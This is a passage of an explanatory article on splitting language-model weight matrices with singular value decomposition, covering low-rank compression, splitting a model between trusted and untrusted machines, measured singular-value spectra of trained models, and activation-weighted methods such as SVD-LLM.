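# Splitting a language model into partial models with singular value and low-rank decompositions

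## What is a singular value decomposition, and how does it cut a weight matrix in two?

A singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any matrix (a rectangular table of numbers) as a sum of very simple matrices, sorted from largest to smallest. It dates from the 1870s and is now a standard tool in statistics, numerical computing and data compression. Because a language model consists mostly of large matrices, an SVD can also split the model in two, with the largest pieces of each matrix in one part and everything else in the other. Some engineers do this to make a model smaller, keeping the largest pieces and discarding the rest. Others do it to run a valuable model on a machine they do not trust, holding back the largest pieces and putting only the rest on that machine.

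### The matrices inside a language model

Almost every language model is a transformer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Compression Algorithms for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard layout. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer at a time. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each vector separately.

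The attention sublayer uses four weight matrices, which are tables of trained numbers. $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more that other token's value contributes to the result. $W^O$ then mixes the result into a new vector of $d$ numbers. Attention runs in several parallel heads, each with its own narrow query, key and value matrices. Stacking the heads' matrices gives one $d$ by $d$ matrix of each kind. The feed-forward sublayer has two weight matrices. The first expands the vector from $d$ numbers to a larger count, by convention $4d$. A simple nonlinear function then adjusts each number, and the second matrix shrinks the vector back to $d$ numbers.

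All six matrices work the same way. A weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns takes an input vector $x$ of $n$ numbers and produces an output vector of $m$ numbers. Output number $i$ is the sum of the products of each number in row $i$ and the matching number in $x$, so computing the whole output takes $mn$ multiplications. The operation is linear, so $(A+B)x = Ax + Bx$ for any two matrices $A$ and $B$ of the same shape. Splitting a weight matrix relies on this fact. If $W = A + B$, running the input through $A$ and $B$ separately and adding the two outputs gives exactly what $W$ would have given.

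### The decomposition and the cut

There are endless ways to write $W$ as a sum. The SVD picks out this one:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r > 0.$$

Each $v_j$ is a list of $n$ numbers, an input direction, and each $u_j$ is a list of $m$ numbers, an output direction. Every direction has length 1. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The numbers $\sigma_j$ are the singular values. ($U$ and $V$ just hold the directions as columns, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values on its diagonal.)

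Each term of the sum, $\sigma_j u_j v_j^\top$, is a singular component. It is a matrix of the same shape as $W$, and every row is a multiple of $v_j^\top$. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has, so a singular component has rank one. The rank of $W$ is $r$, the number of non-zero singular values, and it cannot exceed the smaller of $m$ and $n$.

The formula is easier to read as a procedure:

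$$Wx = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j\,(v_j^\top x)\,u_j .$$

Each component takes how far the input points along $v_j$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_j$, and outputs that much of $u_j$. The component's response to its input direction therefore grows with $\sigma_j$ and is close to zero when $\sigma_j$ is tiny.

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition. The proof in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, finds one component at a time. The first component consists of the unit input $v_1$ that $W$ stretches the most, the amount of stretch $\sigma_1$, and the direction $u_1$ of the output. $W$ sends every input perpendicular to $v_1$ to an output perpendicular to $u_1$, so the rest of the matrix acts on a smaller space, where the same step applies again. In *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition* (1993), Stewart traces the first publication of the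 decomposition to Eugenio Beltrami in 1873 and this argument to Camille Jordan, who found the decomposition independently a year later. For a matrix with $m \ge n$, the computation takes on the order of $mn^2$ steps, or about 70 billion for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, but it only has to be done once.

To cut the matrix, choose a number $k$, the split rank, and group the components:

$$W = \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j u_j v_j^\top}_{\text{retained part } W_k} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j=k+1}^{r} \sigma_j u_j v_j^\top}_{\text{residual part } R_k}.$$

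The retained part, $W_k$, holds the $k$ largest components. The residual part holds the rest and is easiest to compute as $W - W_k$. The two parts add up to $W$ for every choice of $k$, because the split only sorts the components into two groups. Apart from rounding error, nothing is lost unless one of the parts is dropped from the calculation.

Engineers usually split only some of a model's matrices and leave the others whole. A partial model holds only one of the two parts of each split matrix, and it need not work by itself. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) deliberately use this loose definition in *SLIP*, a Microsoft design for dividing a model between two machines. It allows a partial model to be only disconnected fragments of a network.

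### A two-by-two example

The whole construction fits in a matrix small enough to check by hand. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 3 & -5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & -15 \\ -15 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input directions of $W$ are the eigenvectors of $W^\top W$, the vectors that $W^\top W$ rescales without turning. The scaling factors are the squared singular values. Here $W^\top W$ maps $(1,-1)$ to $(40,-40)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(10,10)$, so the singular values are $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{40} \approx 6.32$ and $\sigma_2 = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, and the input directions are $v_1 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$.

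Applying $W$ to these inputs gives the output directions. $W$ takes $(1,-1)$ to $(4,8)$, so $u_1 = (1,2)/\sqrt5$, and it takes $(1,1)$ to $(4,-2)$, so $u_2 = (2,-1)/\sqrt5$. These directions are perpendicular, as the decomposition requires, since $1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot(-1) = 0$.

Now split at $k=1$. Multiplying out the two components gives

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 4 & -4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

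Adding the two parts entry by entry gives back $W$: $2+2=4$, $-2+2=0$, $4-1=3$, $-4-1=-5$. Keeping only the retained part leaves the residual part as the error, and its squared entries sum to $4+4+1+1=10$, which is $\sigma_2^2$. The squared entries of $W$ sum to $16+0+9+25=50$, which is $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$. The tail energy is the residual part's share of that total, here 10 out of 50, or 20%.

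On the input $(1,-1)$, the full matrix and the retained part both give $(4,8)$, and the residual part gives zero. On $(1,1)$, the full matrix gives $(4,-2)$, but the retained part gives zero and the residual part gives the full output. So although the retained part has 80% of the energy, it can reproduce the full matrix's output exactly or give zero, depending on the input.

### Why the largest components are the best ones to keep

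No rank-one matrix comes closer to $W$ than $W_1$, which has a squared error of 10. For example, keeping the second row of $W$, $(3,-5)$, and replacing the first row with the nearest multiple of it gives a squared error of about 11.8.

The general result is the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem: among all matrices $B$ of rank at most $k$, none is closer to $W$ than the retained part $W_k$. It holds for both of the usual ways of measuring distance between matrices:

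$$\min_{\operatorname{rank} B \le k} \|W-B\|_F^2 = \sum_{j=k+1}^{r} \sigma_j^2, \qquad \min_{\operatorname{rank} B \le k} \|W-B\|_2 = \sigma_{k+1}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$, used in the example, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The spectral norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input.

*The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) follows the usual attribution, crediting Carl Eckart and Gale Young with the Frobenius-norm case of the approximation result in 1936 and Leon Mirsky with its extension to a family of norms in 1960. Stewart calls the "Eckart-Young" label incorrect because Erhard Schmidt had already proved the result for integral equations in 1907, and Eckart and Young rediscovered it.

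This follows mostly from counting dimensions. Let $B$ be any matrix of rank at most $k$. It sends a subspace of at least $n-k$ dimensions of the input space to zero, and the directions $v_1,\dots,v_{k+1}$ span another $k+1$ dimensions. These add up to at least $n+1$, but the input space has only $n$ dimensions, so some unit vector $z$ lies in both subspaces. $B$ sends $z$ to zero. But $z$ is a combination of directions that $W$ stretches by $\sigma_{k+1}$ or more, so $Wz$ has length at least $\sigma_{k+1}$. $B$ is therefore wrong by at least $\sigma_{k+1}$ on $z$, while the retained part is never wrong by more than that on any input of length 1, which proves the result for the spectral norm. For the Frobenius norm, Hermann Weyl's argument of 1912 (in Stewart's paraphrase) extends the same idea to every singular value of the error, showing that the $i$-th singular value of $W-B$ is at least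 $\sigma_{k+i}$. Squaring and adding these bounds shows that the sum on the left of the display above is at least as large as the tail.

Keeping only the largest components works very well for some data. *Mathematics of Data Science* gives the example of a 1224 by 1632 pixel photograph. With 10 components for each colour channel, the scene is recognisable but smeared. With 100, the image is hard to tell from the original at a glance.

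The theorem concerns a language model's weights, but people care about its answers. For a single layer, dropping the residual part changes the output by at most $\sigma_{k+1}$ times the length of the input (the input $(1,1)$ in the example reaches this limit exactly). This is a worst case for one matrix, so it doesn't reflect which inputs the layer actually receives, or what happens to the error as it passes through dozens of further layers with nonlinear functions in between. Under the theorem, an error of a given size also counts the same wherever in the matrix it falls.

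Hua, Hsu and colleagues (2022) show in *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* how badly plain SVD can damage a model. They trained BERT, an older Google language model with 109.5 million parameters, for several language tasks, then factored its transformer layers to reduce the total to 66.5 million. On CoNLL, a test of tagging names in text, the full model scored 94.1 and the plain SVD version scored 12.0. They also weighted every entry of each matrix by how strongly the task's training error responds to it, and looked for the best low-rank approximation under that weighting. This version scored 86.3 at the same size, even though by the theorem's measure its approximation is no better than plain SVD's and almost certainly worse.

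After some further training on the task, though, the plain SVD model recovered to 92.4 and the weighted one to 94.2. So plain SVD had not destroyed what the model needed for the task, or at least had left a very good starting point for relearning it. Other methods weight the matrix by its typical inputs before decomposing it. *A Survey on Model Compression and Acceleration for Pretrained Language Models* (Xu and McAuley, 2023) reports that one of these, DRONE, also does better than plain SVD.

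### Counting the numbers

A rank-$k$ matrix of shape $m$ by $n$ has $mn$ entries, but it can be stored as the product of an $m$ by $k$ matrix, whose columns are $\sigma_j u_j$, and a $k$ by $n$ matrix, whose rows are $v_j^\top$. Together these hold $k(m+n)$ numbers. In the model's code, two small layers in a row replace one large layer, and the number of multiplications per input also falls from $mn$ to $k(m+n)$.

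The saving is real only if $k(m+n) < mn$, which means that $k$ must stay below the break-even rank

$$k^\ast = \frac{mn}{m+n}.$$

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix the break-even rank is 2048, so a retained part with more than half of the components takes up more room than the original matrix. Cutting such a matrix to 80% of its size means discarding 60% of its components. Elongated matrices can keep a larger share of their components at the same relative size. The table gives the split rank for a square attention matrix and for a feed-forward matrix four times as wide, both of which have 4096 components.

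| Size after factoring, relative to the original | Components kept, 4096 by 4096 | Components kept, 4096 by 16384 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (break-even) | 2048 (50%) | 3276 (80%) |
| 0.8 | 1638 (40%) | 2621 (64%) |
| 0.6 | 1228 (30%) | 1966 (48%) |
| 0.4 | 819 (20%) | 1310 (32%) |

Fewer multiplications do not always make a model faster. In *LowRankArena*, a shared benchmark for SVD compression methods, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) factored Meta's Llama-3.1-8B down to 0.6 of its size and timed it on one graphics card. With long prompts, the first word of the reply came 3.4 times sooner. But when the replies were long, the whole run took about 22 seconds, compared with 15 for the original model. While a model is writing its reply, most of the time goes to moving data and launching operations, so two small multiplications can be slower than one large one.

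The same arithmetic explains why the residual part normally stays a full matrix. With $k = 10$ in the 4096 by 4096 case, the retained part needs only 81,920 numbers, about 0.5% of the original 16.8 million. The residual part has up to 4086 components, and storing it as two thin matrices would take 33.5 million numbers, twice as many as the full table. Refael and colleagues therefore store the retained part as thin matrices and the residual part as an ordinary $m$ by $n$ table. For a square matrix of full rank, this takes the least storage at every split rank below break-even. For the 4096 by 16384 matrix, it no longer does once $k$ passes 819, because the residual part then has few enough components that two thin matrices are smaller than the table.

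Storing both parts takes $mn + k(m+n)$ numbers, more than the $mn$ in the original matrix. Splitting a matrix saves space only if one then discards the residual part.

### Keep ratio and perplexity

The left-hand column of the table is the keep ratio, the number of parameters left after factoring divided by the number before. Shao and colleagues define it over all the matrices $l$ that a method compresses:

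$$\text{keep ratio} = \frac{\sum_l k_l (m_l + n_l)}{\sum_l m_l n_l},$$

with the further condition that the stored numbers keep the same precision. A keep ratio of 0.6 means that 40% of the parameters are gone.

Many papers instead give a "compression ratio" or "compression rate", and different papers define it in opposite ways. In the survey by Park and colleagues, the compression rate is the share of memory saved, so a rate of 60% corresponds to a keep ratio of 0.4. In other papers, 60% can mean the share left. Shao and colleagues complain that the term has no standard definition, and that several papers also include the savings from storing numbers with fewer bits, which are unrelated to the SVD.

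The ratio also depends on which parameters are counted. Hua and colleagues reduced a BERT model from 109.5 million to 66.5 million parameters, a ratio of 0.61. But 23.4 million of the parameters in both versions belong to the table that turns tokens into vectors, which they did not change. Without that table, the ratio is about 0.50.

The usual yardstick for the damage is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Run the model over a text of $N$ tokens, note the probability $p_i$ that it gave to each token that actually came next, and compute

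$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Big).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perfect predictor would score 1, and there is no upper limit. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would score 10. Shao and colleagues measure perplexity on separate blocks of 2048 tokens from two sources, WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) and C4 (general web pages). The uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B scores 6.24 on WikiText-2 and 9.10 on C4, so scores are comparable only when they are measured on the same text in the same way.

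### Two uses of the same cut

In compression, the engineer keeps the retained part, deletes the residual part and accepts some loss of quality. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the five SVD-style methods that Shao and colleagues compared raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 6.24 to 9.01 at a keep ratio of 0.8, and to 24.50 at 0.6. When the matrix is instead divided between machines, both parts are kept. A trusted machine holds the retained part in secret and does its $k(m+n)$ multiplications, while an untrusted machine does the $mn$ multiplications of the residual part. The sum of their outputs equals the original matrix's output, so the model loses no accuracy. The split rank is far smaller than in compression, because the trusted machine is more expensive and should do as little as possible. The hope is that the few components it withholds are the ones a thief would need. *SLIP-SEC* (2025),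 which formalizes this kind of scheme, describes the SVD as a "principled and effective heuristic" for choosing them. It is a heuristic because the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem shows that the retained part is the best approximation of the weights, but not how much a thief could rebuild from the residual part.

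## How close to low rank are the weight matrices of trained language models?

The weight matrices of trained language models usually have full rank, so removing any component changes the matrix. Matrices differ in how quickly the contributions of their components shrink. A matrix's spectrum is the list of its singular values from largest to smallest. In trained language models, the spectrum typically starts with a few large values, and the many remaining values fall slowly.

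*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports singular values for one matrix in Google's Gemma, the output matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The largest is about 410, the second 107, the tenth 44 and the twentieth 32. The values fall almost fourfold from the first to the second, but only about threefold from the second to the twentieth. In Alibaba's Qwen, the same matrix has an even steeper drop after the first value, and then the values level off.

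*SLTrain* (2024) shows a similar pattern in the last attention layer of a small Llama-style model with 60 million parameters, where the singular values fall rapidly and then much more steadily. After the researchers removed the 128 largest components from that layer's output matrix, 97% of the remaining entries were smaller than 0.04, but together these small entries had a large effect. When the researchers kept only the rank-128 part, perplexity rose from 34 to 36,633, about what a model would score by guessing evenly among 36,000 words. Adding back the largest 3% of the residual part's entries only lowered it to 5,294.

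### Tail energy and stable rank

Two numbers help to describe such spectra. One is the tail energy from the two-by-two example, which the first formula below gives for any split rank $k$. The other is the stable rank $s$, which compares the sum of all the squared singular values with the largest square alone:

$$\text{tail energy}(k) = \frac{\sum_{j>k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_2^2}.$$

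The stable rank is 1 if a single component has all the energy, and equals the ordinary rank if all the non-zero singular values are the same.

A made-up matrix with 4096 components shows that a matrix can have a low stable rank without being close to low rank. Its first singular value is 50, the next nine are 20 each, and the other 4086 fall in a straight line from 2 to 0. The squares sum to $2500 + 3600 + 5448 = 11{,}548$, so the stable rank is $11{,}548/2500 \approx 4.6$, but the tail energy at $k=10$ is $5448/11{,}548$, or 47%. The table compares this matrix with one whose singular values start at 50 and halve every ten components, and with a 4096 by 4096 matrix of random numbers. The last row uses the split rank that gives a square matrix of this size a keep ratio of 0.6.

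| | Steep start, long body | Exponential decay | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 4.6 | 7.7 | 1024 |
| Tail energy at k = 10 | 47% | 25% | 99% |
| Tail energy at k = 100 | 44% | under 0.001% | 91% |
| Tail energy at k = 1228 | 16% | practically 0 | 30% |

The first matrix has the lowest stable rank but a very heavy tail, and keeping 100 components instead of 10 hardly reduces it. The exponential one has a higher stable rank but almost no energy left after 100 components. A low stable rank therefore means only that the first component is large. A high stable rank $s$ is more informative because it puts a lower bound on the tail energy. The first component has a share $1/s$ of the total energy, and none of the other retained components can have more, so $k$ components retain at most $k/s$ and the tail has at least $1 - k/s$.

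Some papers, such as *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2025), define stable rank without the squares, as $\|W\|_F/\|W\|_2$. A matrix with a stable rank of 100 by the formula above has a stable rank of 10 by this definition.

### What a random matrix would look like

Engineers usually fill weight matrices with random numbers before training, which makes a random matrix the natural baseline. Its spectrum is predictable. If the entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, then for a large $m$ by $n$ matrix with $m \le n$ nearly all singular values lie between

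$$\tau(\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{m}) \quad\text{and}\quad \tau(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{m}),$$

and they follow a fixed curve, the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which dates from 1967. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix the range runs from 0 to $128\tau$. For a 4096 by 16384 matrix it runs from $64\tau$ to $192\tau$, so even the smallest singular value is a third of the largest.

Singular values outside the random range are called outliers and are usually attributed to training. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested this explanation on BERT, Pythia (an open research model) and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran text through each model, found the directions along which each layer's inputs vary, and checked whether the matrix's input directions lined up with them. In a feed-forward matrix of BERT, the components outside the random range matched these directions closely, while those inside matched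 much less. In an attention-output matrix of Pythia, every singular value fell inside the range and no component matched notably. This is decent evidence that outliers reflect something learned from data.

The random-looking body can still matter to the network. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, keeping the weights of one close to their random starting values. Removing the smallest 20% of the singular values from the hidden layers barely affected the ordinary network but made the nearly random one much less accurate. Later layers can come to depend on the details of a random matrix, even if training never changed it.

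In this literature, a "heavy-tailed" spectrum has unusually many *large* singular values, whereas tail energy measures the small ones.

### Measurements by layer type and depth

The attention matrices differ sharply from one another. In all three models Staats and colleagues examined, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, which stayed near the random curve. The key and value matrices also had clear outliers in the middle layers of Pythia and Llama. The twentieth layer of Pythia had many more large singular values than the second.

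*Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (Garbers and Oh, 2026) compared eleven GPT-2-style models trained on different languages and texts. It used another measure, effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to 1. This is roughly the number of components that carry substantial weight. Effective rank fell in the last few layers, most of all in the attention-output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix, the two that write results back into the token's vector. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) also found lower effective rank in the later feed-forward matrices of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

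The results for attention-output matrices are hard to reconcile, since Staats and colleagues found these matrices to be the closest to random. But the results come from different models and layers, and the random-looking examples are mostly from middle layers or from averages over all layers.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori measured stable rank in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2. It varied with matrix type and layer, but for every type it was far below the matrix dimension. As the made-up example shows, a matrix with such a low stable rank can have almost any amount of tail energy.

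Two papers make stronger claims. *Metis* (2025), a paper on training models with four-bit numbers, says that a few singular values carry most of the energy in key and feed-forward matrices from the first and last layers of Llama-3 8B. Refael and colleagues justify their split partly by an "exponential decay" of the singular values in the important layers of several popular models. They support this with plots but do not fit a curve.

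The singular values probably don't decay exponentially across the whole spectrum. If they did, and fast enough to justify a tiny split rank, an engineer could discard well over half of the components with almost no loss in quality, as the table shows. But in the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, the best SVD-style method nearly quadrupled the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B at a keep ratio of 0.6.

Direct fits also suggest a slow decline. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, fitted a power law to the larger half of each spectrum and got an exponent of about 2.85 for Llama-3.1. If the law held exactly, the singular values would shrink by only about 17% each time their position in the ordering doubled, and the thousandth would still be about 29% as large as the tenth. Neither result rules out a steep, roughly exponential decline at the start, which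 may be all that the plots of Refael and colleagues show. Their claim is also limited to important layers, and their experiments use older or smaller models.

### Do the small singular values matter?

Sharma and colleagues found that deleting small components can make a model better at some tasks. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), replaces only one matrix in one layer with its retained part and involves no further training. For each test, they tried many combinations of layer, matrix and split rank on 20% of the questions, picked the best, and scored it on the other 80%. Across three models and eight tests, accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 pairings, though sometimes by less than a point.

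| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Components kept in the reduced matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, recalling facts (CounterFact) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B, recalling facts (CounterFact) | 35.6% | 37.6% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B, reasoning about beliefs | 44.8% | 63.4% | 1% |
| GPT-J, long-answer questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 10% |

The gains came mostly from reducing the rank of feed-forward matrices in later layers. Doing the same in early layers did harm. On CounterFact, GPT-J improved most on facts that appear rarely in its training data. Before the reduction, it often answered these questions with a common word such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components of the matrix, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suspect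 that the large and small components favour different answers, and that this conflict produces a common word. This is plausible, but they say they don't know why small components would accumulate such noise.

Staats and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten equal groups by size, deleted one group at a time from every matrix of a given type, and measured perplexity on a collection of books. Deleting the largest tenth increased perplexity the most for every matrix type. But in the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth increased it more than deleting some of the middle groups.

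By the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, removing the tenth of the components with the smallest singular values changes the matrix less than removing any other tenth. But a component with a small singular value can still produce a large output if the inputs are large along its input direction. In these feed-forward matrices, the input directions of the smallest components lined up with directions along which the real inputs vary. In a matrix that is far from square, even the smallest singular values start well above zero, so training can shrink some of them relative to the others, and a low value is then something the model learned.

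The two results conflict less than they seem to. Sharma and colleagues cut one matrix, chosen to suit the test, and scored question answering. Staats and colleagues cut every matrix of a type and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. LASER also made that prediction slightly worse, raising GPT-J's perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0 when it reduced the rank of the first feed-forward matrix. So components with small singular values can help a model predict text in general while interfering with its recall of some rarely mentioned facts.

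Staats and colleagues reconcile these findings differently, proposing that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They fine-tuned BERT on yes-or-no questions. When they deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy did not change measurably. When they deleted them afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that the model stores what it learns in fine-tuning largely in the small components.

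The experiment doesn't establish this, because only the model that is cut first gets a round of training afterwards. That training can repair most of the damage, as it did for the plain SVD version of BERT that Hua and colleagues trained further. The Pythia result also counts against the explanation, since small components mattered there without any fine-tuning.

Newer measurements also count against the proposal. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 13 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and other specialised text. The singular values hardly changed, and putting the old ones back into the newly trained matrices caused no loss of quality, so the adaptation lay in the singular vectors. In the attention matrices, the vectors that changed most had singular values near narrow peaks in the spectrum. The researchers could also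 drop up to half of the components of the *change* in the weights, starting with the smallest, without significant loss. The proposal could still hold for fine-tuning BERT on one task, because that differs from continued training on billions of tokens.

Except for the largest singular values, a component's size is an unreliable guide to its importance. Discarding the smallest components of every matrix is likely to do some damage, and where that damage occurs depends on the layer and on what the model is for.

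### What makes a spectrum flatter or steeper

Most of the spectrum's shape comes from the original training run. Zhang and colleagues found that Tulu-3, which other developers made by training Llama-3.1 further, has almost the same spectra as Llama-3.1, while Llama-2's spectra look clearly different. Using only the fitted exponents, they matched 128 derived models to their parents, out of eight candidates, with 98% accuracy. A split rank that suits one generation may therefore not suit the next, even if the models are about the same size.

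*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) goes further and reports that the relative shape of the spectrum settles early in training, long before the weights do. It measures this by the cosine similarity between the current and final lists of singular values, which is high for nearly any two sorted lists of positive numbers. For example, a flat list and one that falls in a straight line to zero score 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. Borodin and colleagues, however, saw real changes in the spectra late in training. After 20 billion tokens, the attention heads of their 1-billion-parameter model had smooth spectra with a few larger values, but from 100 billion tokens onward the spectra developed outliers and several narrow peaks.

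Weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls all weights towards zero, should make spectra steeper. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori proved for a simplified class of networks that stronger weight decay forces a lower average stable rank. In a network made only of matrix multiplications, it drives every weight matrix to rank one. They also saw stable rank fall with stronger weight decay in a tiny network with two hidden layers, even when that network made many errors. Transformers break several of the proof's assumptions. GPT-J and Phi-2 have low stable ranks, which fits the theory but doesn't show that weight decay caused them.

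The optimiser, the rule that turns training errors into weight changes, also affects how close the weight matrices are to low rank. The standard choice is Adam or its variant AdamW, while a newer one, Muon, works on each matrix's update as a whole. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) describes an idealised step in which Muon replaces a proposed update with singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$ by $UV^\top$, which gives every direction in the update the same strength. Muon was designed this way because ordinary updates tend to push weight matrices towards low rank.

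Muon does produce weight matrices with flatter singular value spectra than Adam. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), Muon spread the energy of the weight matrices more evenly from the start of training, on average over ten random seeds. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that training NanoChat, a small open chat model, with Muon gave the query, key and value matrices a higher stable rank than training it with Adam. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW collapsed the stable rank of a very small language model, while Muon preserved it and the model trained with Muon predicted unseen text better. In a matching test on images, AdamW did not collapse the rank, and the model trained with AdamW performed better.

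The flatness of the weight spectrum seems to depend mainly on the largest singular values of each update. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports that in an image classifier, evening out only those values was enough to keep the weight spectrum stable, though the full gain in accuracy required evening out all the singular values.

A flatter spectrum makes both uses of the split harder because it leaves more of the matrix in the residual part. With a split rank of 10, the bound $1 - k/s$ means that the residual part has at least 80% of the energy of a matrix with a stable rank of 50, and at least 95% for a stable rank of 200. These experiments used small models, so it is still unknown how much flatter Muon makes the matrices of a large commercial model.

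## Which components should the retained part contain?

Plain SVD ranks the components of a weight matrix by singular value alone. That is the right order if a layer's inputs point in every direction equally often, but real inputs strongly favour some directions.

The two-by-two matrix from the first section shows how much this can matter. Suppose that its inputs have these statistics:

$$C = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

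Each entry of $C$ is the average product of two input numbers. (Papers call $C$ the input covariance, although the methods below do not subtract the average input first.) Here both input numbers have an average square of 1, and the 0.9 means that they nearly always rise and fall together. Inputs near a multiple of $(1,1)$ are common, and inputs near a multiple of $(1,-1)$ are rare. If a matrix $B$ replaces $W$, the expected squared error of the output is

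$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(W-B)x\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big((W-B)\,C\,(W-B)^\top\big),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Keeping the larger component leaves an error matrix with rows $(2,2)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which contribute 15.2 and 3.8, or 19 in total. Keeping the smaller component leaves rows $(2,-2)$ and $(4,-4)$, which contribute only 0.8 and 3.2, or 4 in total. Plain SVD keeps 80% of the energy and makes almost five times the error.

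### Whitening the matrix before decomposing it

The remedy is to minimise the error in the output instead of the error in the weights. $C$ has a square root $C^{1/2}$, a symmetric matrix that gives $C$ when multiplied by itself, and this turns the expected error into an ordinary distance between two matrices:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(W-B)x\|^2 = \|(W-B)\,C^{1/2}\|_F^2 = \|WC^{1/2} - BC^{1/2}\|_F^2.$$

By the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, the closest matrix to $WC^{1/2}$ of rank at most $k$ is its own truncated SVD. If $C^{1/2}$ has an inverse, one can undo the scaling and get the best $B$ exactly:

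$$B = \big(WC^{1/2}\big)_k\, C^{-1/2}.$$

The error that remains is the sum of the squared singular values that the truncation discards from $WC^{1/2}$.

In the example, $C$ multiplies $(1,1)$ by 1.9 and $(1,-1)$ by 0.1. These happen to be the input directions of $W$, so the scaling changes only the singular values, to $\sqrt{40 \times 0.1} = 2$ and $\sqrt{10 \times 1.9} \approx 4.36$. This reverses their order, so truncation now keeps the component that leaves an error of 4.

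Engineers call this step whitening, because the rescaled inputs $C^{-1/2}x$ vary equally in all directions, like white noise. In *SVD-LLM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) run 256 calibration samples of text through the model. They collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and use $XX^\top$ in place of $C$. They replace the square root with the Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix $S$ with $SS^\top = XX^\top$. Any such $S$ gives the same $B$, because it differs from the square root only by a rotation. They prove that dropping one component of $WS$ with singular value $\sigma$ causes an output error of exactly $\sigma$ over the calibration data.

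The solution has a simpler form. Let $U_k$ hold the first $k$ output directions of $WS$ as columns. When one multiplies everything out, $S$ and its inverse cancel:

$$B = U_k U_k^\top W.$$

The best retained part computes the original output and projects it onto the $k$ directions along which the real outputs vary most. The residual part produces everything perpendicular to those directions.

*Dobi-SVD* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) truncates a layer's outputs instead of its weights. For a single layer with fixed inputs, this is not the fundamentally different approach the paper presents it as, because the update also multiplies $W$ by a projection onto the leading output directions. It gives the same matrix as the form above if those directions are computed from the whole calibration sample at once. Dobi-SVD approximates them by merging directions batch by batch. Its more distinctive step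 is how it sets the split ranks.

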